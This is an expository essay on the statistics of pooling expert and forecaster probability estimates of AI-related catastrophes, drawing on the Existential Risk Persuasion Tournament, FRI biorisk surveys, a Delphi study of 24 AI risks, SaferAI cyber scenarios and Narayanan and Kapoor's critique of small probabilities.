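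Members of each group disagreed much more than these medians suggest. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the question about AI and extinction by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the 29 AI specialists gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty, but two gave far lower ones. For 2030, the specialists' answers spanned a factor of roughly 10 billion.

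If answers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1% and 100%, roughly as the AI specialists' answers for 2100 appear to be, the median is 3.2%, the geometric mean of odds is 3.9%, and the mean is around 14%. Under this rough model, someone who wanted the specialists' view of the expected harm could get a figure more than four times too low by using the published median.

The median can also look more certain than it is. Readers of the announcement noticed that the 95% confidence intervals for total extinction risk were narrow, with upper ends only two to five times the lower ends. Such an interval describes how much the median might change with a different sample of similar people. For 88 people, it runs from roughly the 35th to the 54th smallest answer, so its width depends on how closely the middle answers agree. The sceptics could lower their estimates a millionfold without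 changing the interval. It also leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty.

More than half of the superforecasters gave answers below 0.1% for 2030. With a cutoff at that level, setting the lower answers to zero would make their median zero, while raising them to the cutoff would make it 0.1%, a thousand times the original. Neither treatment would change either group's median for 2100, because both medians are above the cutoff.

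### Why discussion did not bring the groups together

If the participants had disagreed because they knew different things, sharing what they knew should have brought their views closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, which is easier when no result will prove them wrong for decades. In line with this, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

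Much of the evidence in the tournament was available to everyone, so the problem of separate evidence is less important there. But pooling could not remove any bias the participants shared. The background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which gave 5%. If those numbers drew everyone's answers towards 5%, no pooling rule would reveal it.

The format may partly explain why the groups did not persuade each other. Some participants who commented on the announcement described slow exchanges in written threads among mostly anonymous teammates. One said that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another had wanted to arrange calls to discuss the assumptions behind the disagreements.

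### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute used medians again in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The medians, quoted earlier, were 0.3% a year at baseline, as much as 1.5% with more capable AI, and 0.4% with more capable AI and safeguards.

The Forecasting Research Institute took separate medians for the experts and for 22 generalist forecasters with strong records, and the two groups' answers were similar. Participants considered thirteen possible advances in AI ability, as well as measures to reduce the risk. The 0.4% figure assumes safeguards that include a requirement that the most capable models stay proprietary, so it doesn't apply if anyone can download those models.

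An assessor who wants to know how much AI adds to the risk will probably subtract one median from another, 1.5% minus 0.3%. The result is not necessarily what the median expert thinks AI adds. Here are three invented experts:

| | Baseline | With more capable AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.4 points |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0 |
| Expert C | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 point |
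| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.0 point |

The difference between the medians is 1.2 points, but the median increase is 1.0. The mean doesn't have this problem, as the difference between the means and the mean difference are both 0.8 points. With medians, the assessor should work out the change for each person before pooling. The Forecasting Research Institute did something like this in its 2026 survey, where it calculated AI's share of total catastrophic risk separately for each respondent. The median share was about two-thirds in a world of rapid AI progress and roughly 30% in a world of slow progress. (Medians of separate harms don't add up to the median total either, which the next section explains.)

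### A later survey, before and after an experiment

In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. This time an outbreak counted if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage, whether it came from an attack or a laboratory accident. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range.

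With a cutoff of 0.1%, at least a quarter of these answers would be too low to use. Setting them to zero or raising them to 0.1% would leave the median at 0.3%. Deleting them would raise the median to somewhere between 0.3% and 1%.

The forecasters also predicted the result of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI's abilities in biology. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus, some with the internet alone and some with language models from mid-2025 as well. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, against 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% with the models and 12% without.

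Three months after the original survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together, whereas months of argument in the tournament had hardly changed anyone's mind. The forecasters had already predicted the trial's result before learning it, but they had also seen each other's forecasts, so it isn't clear how much of the agreement came from the trial.

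If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If half the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%. In the 25% case, the fivefold rise in laboratory success only about doubles the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

### Who is on the panel and how much each person counts

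Each rule above gives everyone equal weight, but an assessor can give some people more, using weights that add up to one. For the mean, the assessor multiplies each estimate by that person's weight and adds the results. For the geometric mean of odds, the assessor raises each person's odds to the power of their weight and multiplies the results.

Choosing good weights requires a record of who has been right. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* builds a triangular distribution from each set of lowest, most likely and highest values that experts gave, then averages the distributions with equal weights. The paper could also test unequal weights because it had data on what actually happened, but nobody has comparable data on AI-enabled catastrophes.

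One substitute is to give more weight to people who do well on related questions. Parry and colleagues ranked their forecasters by how well they predicted the laboratory trial. The best fifth gave a median estimate of 0.18% for the outbreak risk, compared with 0.3% for everyone. But this top group had only 15 people, and the cutoff was arbitrary. It is also uncertain whether someone who can predict how novices do in a laboratory can predict how often people will release a pathogen.

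In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the participants who best predicted other participants' views gave lower estimates of every risk, so giving them more weight would lower the pooled estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on short-range questions, which gives little reason to favor either group.

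An assessor who uses equal weights must also decide whether to apply them to people or to groups. Suppose the assessor treats each of the tournament's 88 superforecasters as answering 0.38% on extinction from AI by 2100, and each of the 29 AI specialists as answering 3%. The mean is 1.0% if every person counts equally and 1.7% if the two groups do. The means differ only because the organisers recruited more superforecasters than specialists.

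Recruitment can affect the answers in other ways. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspected that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which might make them more willing to accept arguments for high risk. That is speculation, but a pooled figure does depend on who is willing to spend months discussing existential risk.

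Two apparently separate sources can also reflect the same people's opinions. GovAI's model of epidemics caused by lone attackers gives figures of a similar size to those of Williams and colleagues. But the GovAI paper acknowledges discussions with several of that study's authors and the Forecasting Research Institute's help in running a survey. An assessor who pooled the two as if they were independent would probably count some people's views twice.

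This problem is worse with panels of AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that takes the unweighted median of forecasts from four leading models. In September 2026, the median forecast was a 6% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. The institute's human experts gave 2% in a similar survey a few months earlier.

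The four models' answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The median was 6%, so the middle two answers add up to 12% and the mean of all four is 5.25%. The geometric mean of odds must be about 4.5%. The choice of pooling rule makes little difference when the highest answer is only five times the lowest. But the models learned from much of the same text, including many of the same published forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four people who had each investigated the question independently.

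## Adding separate harms into a total

Once an assessor has a pooled probability for each harm, a government or company will often want to know the total risk, the probability that at least one of the harms occurs. The separate probabilities set limits on this total but don't determine it, because it also depends on how often the harms occur together.

### The lowest and highest possible total

Suppose the five-year probability of an AI-enabled epidemic is 3% and that of an AI-enabled attack on the power grid is 2%. The total can't be lower than 3%, because the epidemic alone is that likely. It is exactly 3% if the grid attack only ever happens alongside the epidemic. It can't be higher than 5%, which it reaches if the two never happen together. For n harms,

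largest of p₁, …, pₙ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ

with a ceiling of 100% if the sum is greater than that. If the harms are independent, the total follows the formula given earlier for alternative paths to one harm,

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ)

which comes to 4.94% in this example, almost the same as the sum. This is true whenever the sum is small, so for rare harms it hardly matters whether they are independent or can never happen together. Treating harms as separate when they nearly always coincide is a much bigger mistake. The twenty harms of 0.05% each in an earlier example have a total of about 1% if they are independent, but only 0.05% if they always occur together.

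The sum of the probabilities is also the expected number of harms, however the harms are related. Expected harm adds up in the same way, as long as one disaster doesn't make another more damaging. An assessor who only needs expected harm can therefore ignore correlations between harms, but must still avoid counting the same damage twice.

### Common causes and overlapping categories

Harms can occur together because they share a cause. Imagine a 10% chance that thieves steal the weights of a powerful model (the numbers needed to run a copy). If they do, there is a 10% chance of an epidemic and, independently, a 10% chance of a grid attack. Without the theft, neither can happen. Each harm then has a probability of 1%, and the chance of at least one is 1.9%, compared with 1.99% if the harms were independent. But the chance of both is 0.1%, ten times what it would be if they were independent.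 A health service and an army that could cope with one of these disasters might not cope with both.

A common cause makes it more likely that all the steps in a chain succeed. With separate harms, it raises both the chance that they all happen and the chance that none do. The total risk, meaning the chance that at least one harm happens, therefore falls even though the worst outcomes become more likely.

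When events share a cause, Murray and colleagues suggest adding that cause to the model as a separate item. If nobody can identify the cause, an assessor can use a copula, a function that leaves each event's probability unchanged and sets how likely the events are to occur together. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of their cyber models for simplicity.

Two categories overlap when the same event can belong to both. If an assessment lists both "bioterrorism" and "misuse of chatbots", a biological attack planned with a chatbot counts under each, and adding the expected harm of the two categories counts its victims twice. Adding is still correct when a common cause produces two separate disasters.

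### How the Delphi study measured 24 risks

The study of 24 risks by Saeri and colleagues raises both problems. It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. Each expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The risks came from an earlier review that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks into 24 categories. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

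For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks under business as usual, and make cost-effective efforts under "pragmatic mitigations".

The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm. Three of them were as follows:

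| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
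| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

On this severity scale, an event can count as a catastrophe without killing anyone. The scale also has no level for a loss of $50 billion. The researchers originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Readers could therefore infer little about expected harm from even a correct total for "at least one catastrophe".

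These are the five risks with the highest average severity, with the mean probability of catastrophe that experts gave for each:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. With mitigations, only five did: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed above 5% in both scenarios.

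Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, not an objective threshold, and note that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. But they also write that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks, so readers could understandably take it for a threshold. Whether a risk falls just above or just below 10% makes little difference to the total, because a risk of 9.9% adds almost as much as one of 10.1%.

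### From 24 probabilities to one

Suppose that 18 of the risks have a probability of exactly 10% and the other six exactly 5%, the lowest values consistent with the results. If they are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ = 89%

Using the published figures for the five risks in the table raises this to 93%. With full overlap, where the other catastrophes happen only alongside one from dangerous capabilities, the total is 21.5%. The probabilities add to at least 210%, so the upper limit is 100%. With pragmatic mitigations, the total is at least 12% under full overlap and at least about 80% under independence.

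None of these totals comes from the experts, and the correlation that Saeri and colleagues warn about could make a large difference. For example, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that safeguards fail across the board, making every risk four times as likely as average to become catastrophic. If the safeguards hold, every risk is a quarter as likely as average. Each risk still has an overall probability of 10% or 5%, but the chance that at least one becomes catastrophic falls from 89% to 53%. The expected number of catastrophic risks is still 2.1, with 8.4 expected if the safeguards fail and about 0.5 if they hold.

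Some common causes are easy to find. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so a developer who fixes that model can reduce several risks at once.

The categories also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what an AI can do, whether through misuse, accident or the AI's own aims. The researchers say an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Their supplement describes the list as designed to be mutually exclusive, but according to the main text, the list's creators put each risk under the most relevant heading without treating the headings as exclusive.

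Two of the categories are closer to causes than to harms. "Competitive dynamics" means that developers race and release unsafe systems, and "governance failure" means that regulators do not keep up. If a company rushed out a model, regulators failed to stop it, and a terrorist used it to start an epidemic that killed two million people, that one epidemic could count as a catastrophe under four of the 24 categories.

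Full overlap is still hard to believe. Using the published figures for the top five, the probabilities of the 24 risks add up to at least 250%, which means that at least 2.5 of them would become catastrophic on average. If the chance of any catastrophe were only 21.5%, an average of more than eleven risks would have to become catastrophic whenever one did. A few headings may well describe the same event, but it is difficult to see why a mass-casualty cyberattack would usually come with catastrophic environmental harm and catastrophic unemployment. The total chance of a catastrophe implied by these estimates is probably well above 21.5% and well below 89%, and the published averages can't narrow that range much further.

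The simplest remedy would be to ask the experts for the probability of at least one catastrophe, as well as the probability of each one. An assessor could then check whether each expert's overall probability lies between their largest single probability and the sum of their separate probabilities.

### Combine each person's answers before pooling

It also matters whether the assessor pools the experts' estimates first or combines the harms first. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. This shows that some people give higher probabilities than others for every kind of disaster, not that the disasters would happen together.

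Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% probability to each of five unrelated harms and another gives 1% to each. Their mean is 10.5% per harm, and combining the five means as if the harms were independent gives a 43% chance of at least one. Calculating that chance separately for each forecaster gives 67% and 5%, which average to 36%. Uncertainty about which forecaster to believe makes the harms correlated, as a common cause would. The first method's result is too high because it ignores the possibility that one forecaster is wrong about all five harms.

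The assessor should therefore work out each person's total before pooling. This requires everyone to answer for every harm, which the Delphi study's experts did not do.

### Means add up, but medians do not

When harms can't happen together, their means add up to the mean total, as in the earlier example of epidemics that start with an accident or an attack. Their medians need not. Here are three invented experts who each worry about a different way that an AI-enabled disaster might begin:

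| | Epidemic | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.2% |
| Expert B | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% | 10.2% |
| Expert C | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Mean | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.2% |

The medians for the three harms add up to 0.3%, although all three experts put the total at 10.2%. For each harm, two of the three experts think it is very unlikely, but no expert thinks that about all three harms. The sum of the medians can also be too high. If each expert instead gave zero to a different harm and 5% to the other two, the medians would add up to 15%, while every expert's total would be 10%.

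The tournament's published results are medians. In an account of its AI forecasts written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar lists the superforecasters' medians for several causes of disaster by 2100 next to their median for all causes together:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
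| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the medians | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Median for all causes | 9.05% | 1% |

For extinction, the all-cause median is more than twice the sum. If these were one forecaster's answers, they would imply that unlisted causes were more likely to end humanity than all the listed ones together. Medians don't support that conclusion, because the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for all causes. Some of the gap may come from unlisted causes and some from the use of medians.

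The organisers also asked for the total separately, without requiring it to match the sum of the parts, and asked about pathogens only in a survey after the tournament, which most but not all participants answered. Overlap should make the sum too high rather than too low, since the participants' reasons for worrying about AI included nuclear wars and pathogens that AI might bring about. The gap is the net result of all these effects, and we can't tell from the medians alone how much each contributed.

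For the same reason, dividing the 0.38% for AI by the 1% for all causes does not give the typical superforecaster's view of AI's share of the risk. Subtraction is even less reliable for the specialists, because their two medians come from different groups. The median for extinction from all causes was 6% among specialists in AI and other fields, while the median for extinction from AI was 3% among AI specialists alone. The difference of 3 percentage points therefore doesn't represent anyone's estimate of the risk from other causes.

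### One million deaths or 800 million

The tournament's estimates for AI are far lower than the Delphi study's. For a catastrophe caused by AI by 2030, Hadshar gives medians of 0.01% for superforecasters and 0.35% for AI specialists. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities alone is 21.5%, about 2,000 times the superforecasters' median and 60 times the specialists'.

Most of this difference need not be disagreement, because the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. A disaster that killed two million people, or a $100 billion loss with no deaths, would be a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in the tournament. Any AI catastrophe that met the tournament's threshold would also meet the Delphi study's definition, so the tournament's probability should be lower. The tournament's 0.35% and the Delphi study's 21.5% could both be correct if at most about one in 60 of the Delphi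 study's catastrophes reached the tournament's threshold.

Other differences matter too. The tournament's forecasts date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and cover about eight years, while the Delphi study's cover five. The tournament reports medians and the Delphi study reports means. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts had no record of accurate forecasting, and may have been unusually worried because they volunteered and rated risks in their own fields.

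They nonetheless call their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. The platform question they cite is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, which is a thousandth of their threshold for deaths and twice their threshold for losses. An order of magnitude is also a loose standard here, because any probability above about 2% is within a factor of ten of 21.5%.

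### Why SaferAI gives no total

In their cyber paper, Murray and colleagues use "total risk" to mean the expected yearly loss from one scenario, and they never add up the losses from their nine scenarios. In the companion paper on their method, they say they would ideally have a single figure to compare with society's tolerance for risk. But they found that experts need a lot of detail about a scenario to estimate it credibly, so they covered fewer scenarios in more depth. When they chose the nine, they also dropped scenarios that were very similar to ones they kept.

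Someone could still add up the nine expected losses. Correlation between the scenarios would not affect the total, but double counting might. Two of the scenarios involve ransomware attacks by similar criminals, one on smaller companies and the other on large ones. Murray and colleagues paired them to see whether AI lets attackers move on to bigger targets. A gang that moves on to large companies has less time for smaller ones, so a sum that assumes full-time attacks on both would be too high.

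The sum would also have to use means, because adding medians or most likely losses doesn't generally give the median or most likely total. Adding the 95th percentiles would generally overstate the 95th percentile of the total, because nine scenarios rarely all have an unusually bad year at once, unless a common cause such as a widely available hacking model affects them all.

To estimate the harm from all AI-assisted cybercrime using the nine scenarios, an assessor would need to know how much of that harm each scenario represents. Murray and colleagues list this as the first step in using a set of scenarios to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the nine scenarios cover a third of the expected loss, the assessor should triple the sum of their estimates, and if they cover a twentieth, multiply it by twenty. Without that share, the sum is at most a lower limit, provided the nine estimates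 are accurate and count no loss twice.

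## How far small probabilities about AI can be trusted

All of this arithmetic starts from people's estimates, and some critics think the estimates for the worst harms are too poor to use. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue this about human extinction caused by AI. They think a government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting open releases of AI models, owes those people reasons they could accept, and that a probability with no method behind it is not such a reason. They don't object to academics forecasting extinction or to companies using the forecasts privately.

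They consider whether a forecaster could persuade a sceptic by citing similar past cases, a theory of how the event would come about, or a record of good judgement. They argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

### Past cases

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that the choice of which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice matters more in politics, where a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction from AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any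 of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Even thousands of past cases may not be enough to estimate a small probability reliably. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a blog post by titotal, discusses a data set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. Extending the power law to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extension covers seven more. The exponent of the power law also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the estimate by a factor of 10^(1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion.

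An employee of Metaculus, a website that collects public forecasts, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in a personal capacity that nuclear escalation has no good reference class either, yet governments still have to judge whether a particular move in a war makes it more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements themselves. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a forecast about an unprecedented event without a number. The criticism is fair, but it shows only that such judgements are hard to avoid, and they could still be very inaccurate.

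Past cases are also much less scarce for some AI-enabled harms than for extinction. SaferAI, for example, could use past attacks to set its baseline for ransomware. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about extinction, and it applies less strongly to fraud or cybercrime.

A reader of their essay argued that AI risk has no baseline like the one astronomers use when they calculate the chance that an asteroid hits Earth if nobody intervenes. People create the risk from AI, and companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of building a product. But an assessor can specify the conditions a probability assumes, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it asked about epidemics with and without safeguards, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities of extinction from AI are useless.

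### Theory

Asteroids are also Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a risk that can be estimated from theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often larger ones happen. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Together these give a probability for an event that no human has seen. But titotal notes that nobody can reliably estimate the chance that we would deflect the asteroid.

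No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it will perform about as many calculations as a human brain, and assuming a figure for the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far weaker than the ones about asteroids. They add that this work does not address whether people would lose control of the AI.

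A theory can also be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that when an assessed risk is low, the possibility of error in the assessment often outweighs it. Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the risk is really 1%. The overall probability is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the two 1% estimates, which are not from the model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that anyone who allows for such errors has to guess.

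The chance that a model is wrong matters much less when the model gives a high probability, and the same is true of paths to a harm that nobody has listed. If a model gives 10% and has the same 1% chance of error, the probability after allowing for that error is between 9.9% and 10.9%.

### How many forecasts a test needs

The remaining option is to trust people with good forecasting records. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction. They also argue that the usual scoring methods barely penalise forecasters who overestimate rare events.

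Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F reports it exactly, while G never reports less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make about 100 million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the same chance of a better Brier score.

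These enormous numbers depend on F and G answering different questions, because luck in the questions then swamps the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%. Call G's lowest permitted forecast ε. On those questions, F's average advantage in logarithmic score is about ε/4, and the variance of the difference is also about ε/4. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the number of such questions must be about

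1.645² × 4/ε ≈ 10.8/ε

With ε at 1%, about 1,100 questions are enough, or about 800 with the Brier score. If G's limit were 0.1%, the test would take ten times as many.

Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of overestimation "simply empirically undetectable". That is right about extinction, since nobody can collect a thousand comparable cases, but too strong for events that are unlikely in any one case but common overall, such as deaths from lightning or failures of a widely used machine.

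They also argue that the logarithmic score encourages forecasters to give high probabilities. Someone who gives 1% to events with a true probability of one in a million loses about 0.01 per question compared with a perfect forecaster. Someone who gives one in a million to events with a true probability of 1% loses about 0.08. Giving zero to an event that happens incurs an infinite loss, which no later forecasts can make up for. An uncertain forecaster therefore has a reason to report a probability towards the high end of their range.

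But forecasters can expect the best score by reporting the mean of their range, which is the figure an assessor needs for expected harm. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.01% or 1%, the best answer under the score is the mean, 0.34%. That figure isn't exaggerated just because it is 34 times the median.

### What an uneventful record can show

People sometimes argue that a risk must be small because the harm has not happened yet, but how small depends on how many times it could have happened. Suppose the harm had probability p in each of n independent, comparable cases and never occurred. The chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small and falls to 5% when np is about 3. If p were above about 3/n, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases would be less than 5%, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n.

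| Rate to rule out | Cases needed without an event |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million |

If one event occurs in n cases, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, so one event in 3,000 cases shows only that the rate is below 0.16%. The bound limits how high the rate could plausibly be but doesn't estimate it. After 30 cases with no events, the true rate could be 9% or one in a billion.

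If each year counts as one case, it takes 3,000 uneventful years to confirm that a yearly risk is below 0.1%. Four uneventful years, roughly the time since the release of ChatGPT, rule out only yearly risks above 53%. (This figure uses the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for so few cases.) The years are also not really comparable, since AI can do much more now than in 2022. For extinction, the record is even less informative, because nobody would be alive to record the event.

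The rule is more useful for single steps. If a model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests that an evaluator sends it, its failure rate on requests of that kind is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Splitting a harm into steps can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose an attack needs two steps, and testers try each one 300 times without success. The upper bound is then 1% for each step and 0.01% for their product, with at least 90% confidence that both step bounds hold. Testing the whole attack directly would take 30,000 trials to reach the same 0.01% bound at 95% confidence.

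This works only if the testers resemble real attackers and the people who try the second step resemble those who would get past the first. That is often doubtful, because real attackers look for the requests most likely to work, and an evaluator who finds no failures on a list of test requests may learn little about those.

### The tournament's short-range questions

Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting AI milestones, because people can check those forecasts within a few years, but they warn that the definitions are often too weak. When they wrote, Metaculus users put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

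The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included many questions of this sort. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

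Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favoured the formulas. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not beat the trend formula.

Both groups underestimated AI. The institute compared their forecasts with what AI achieved on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The tests were MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). These are the probabilities that each group gave to the results that occurred:

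| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were not independent, since faster progress in AI makes all of them more likely. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. Even with the strongest possible link between them, the chance can't exceed the lowest figure, 2.3%. This is a good reason to be wary of superforecasters' low probabilities for what AI will be able to do. It also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that, if we use such forecasts at all, we should prefer forecasting experts' to AI experts'.

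Participants overestimated progress in climate technology, however, so they were not generally too cautious about new technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million.

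Accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction or other long-term risks. The institute had hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust, but an assessor can't use these results to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 and the AI specialists' 3%. Skill at forecasting two or three years ahead may be unrelated to skill at forecasting eighty years ahead, or 38 questions may be too few to show a relationship.

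Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, had expected unclear results. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he said that people who disagreed about long-term risk often made similar short-term forecasts. The start of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1%, and specialists put it at 9%.

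Even those answers may not bring people's estimates closer together. The institute later gathered 22 people with opposing views of AI risk and had them look for questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds. Hadshar reports that the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Karger said the best question they found would be expected to narrow an initial gap of 25 percentage points by only about one.

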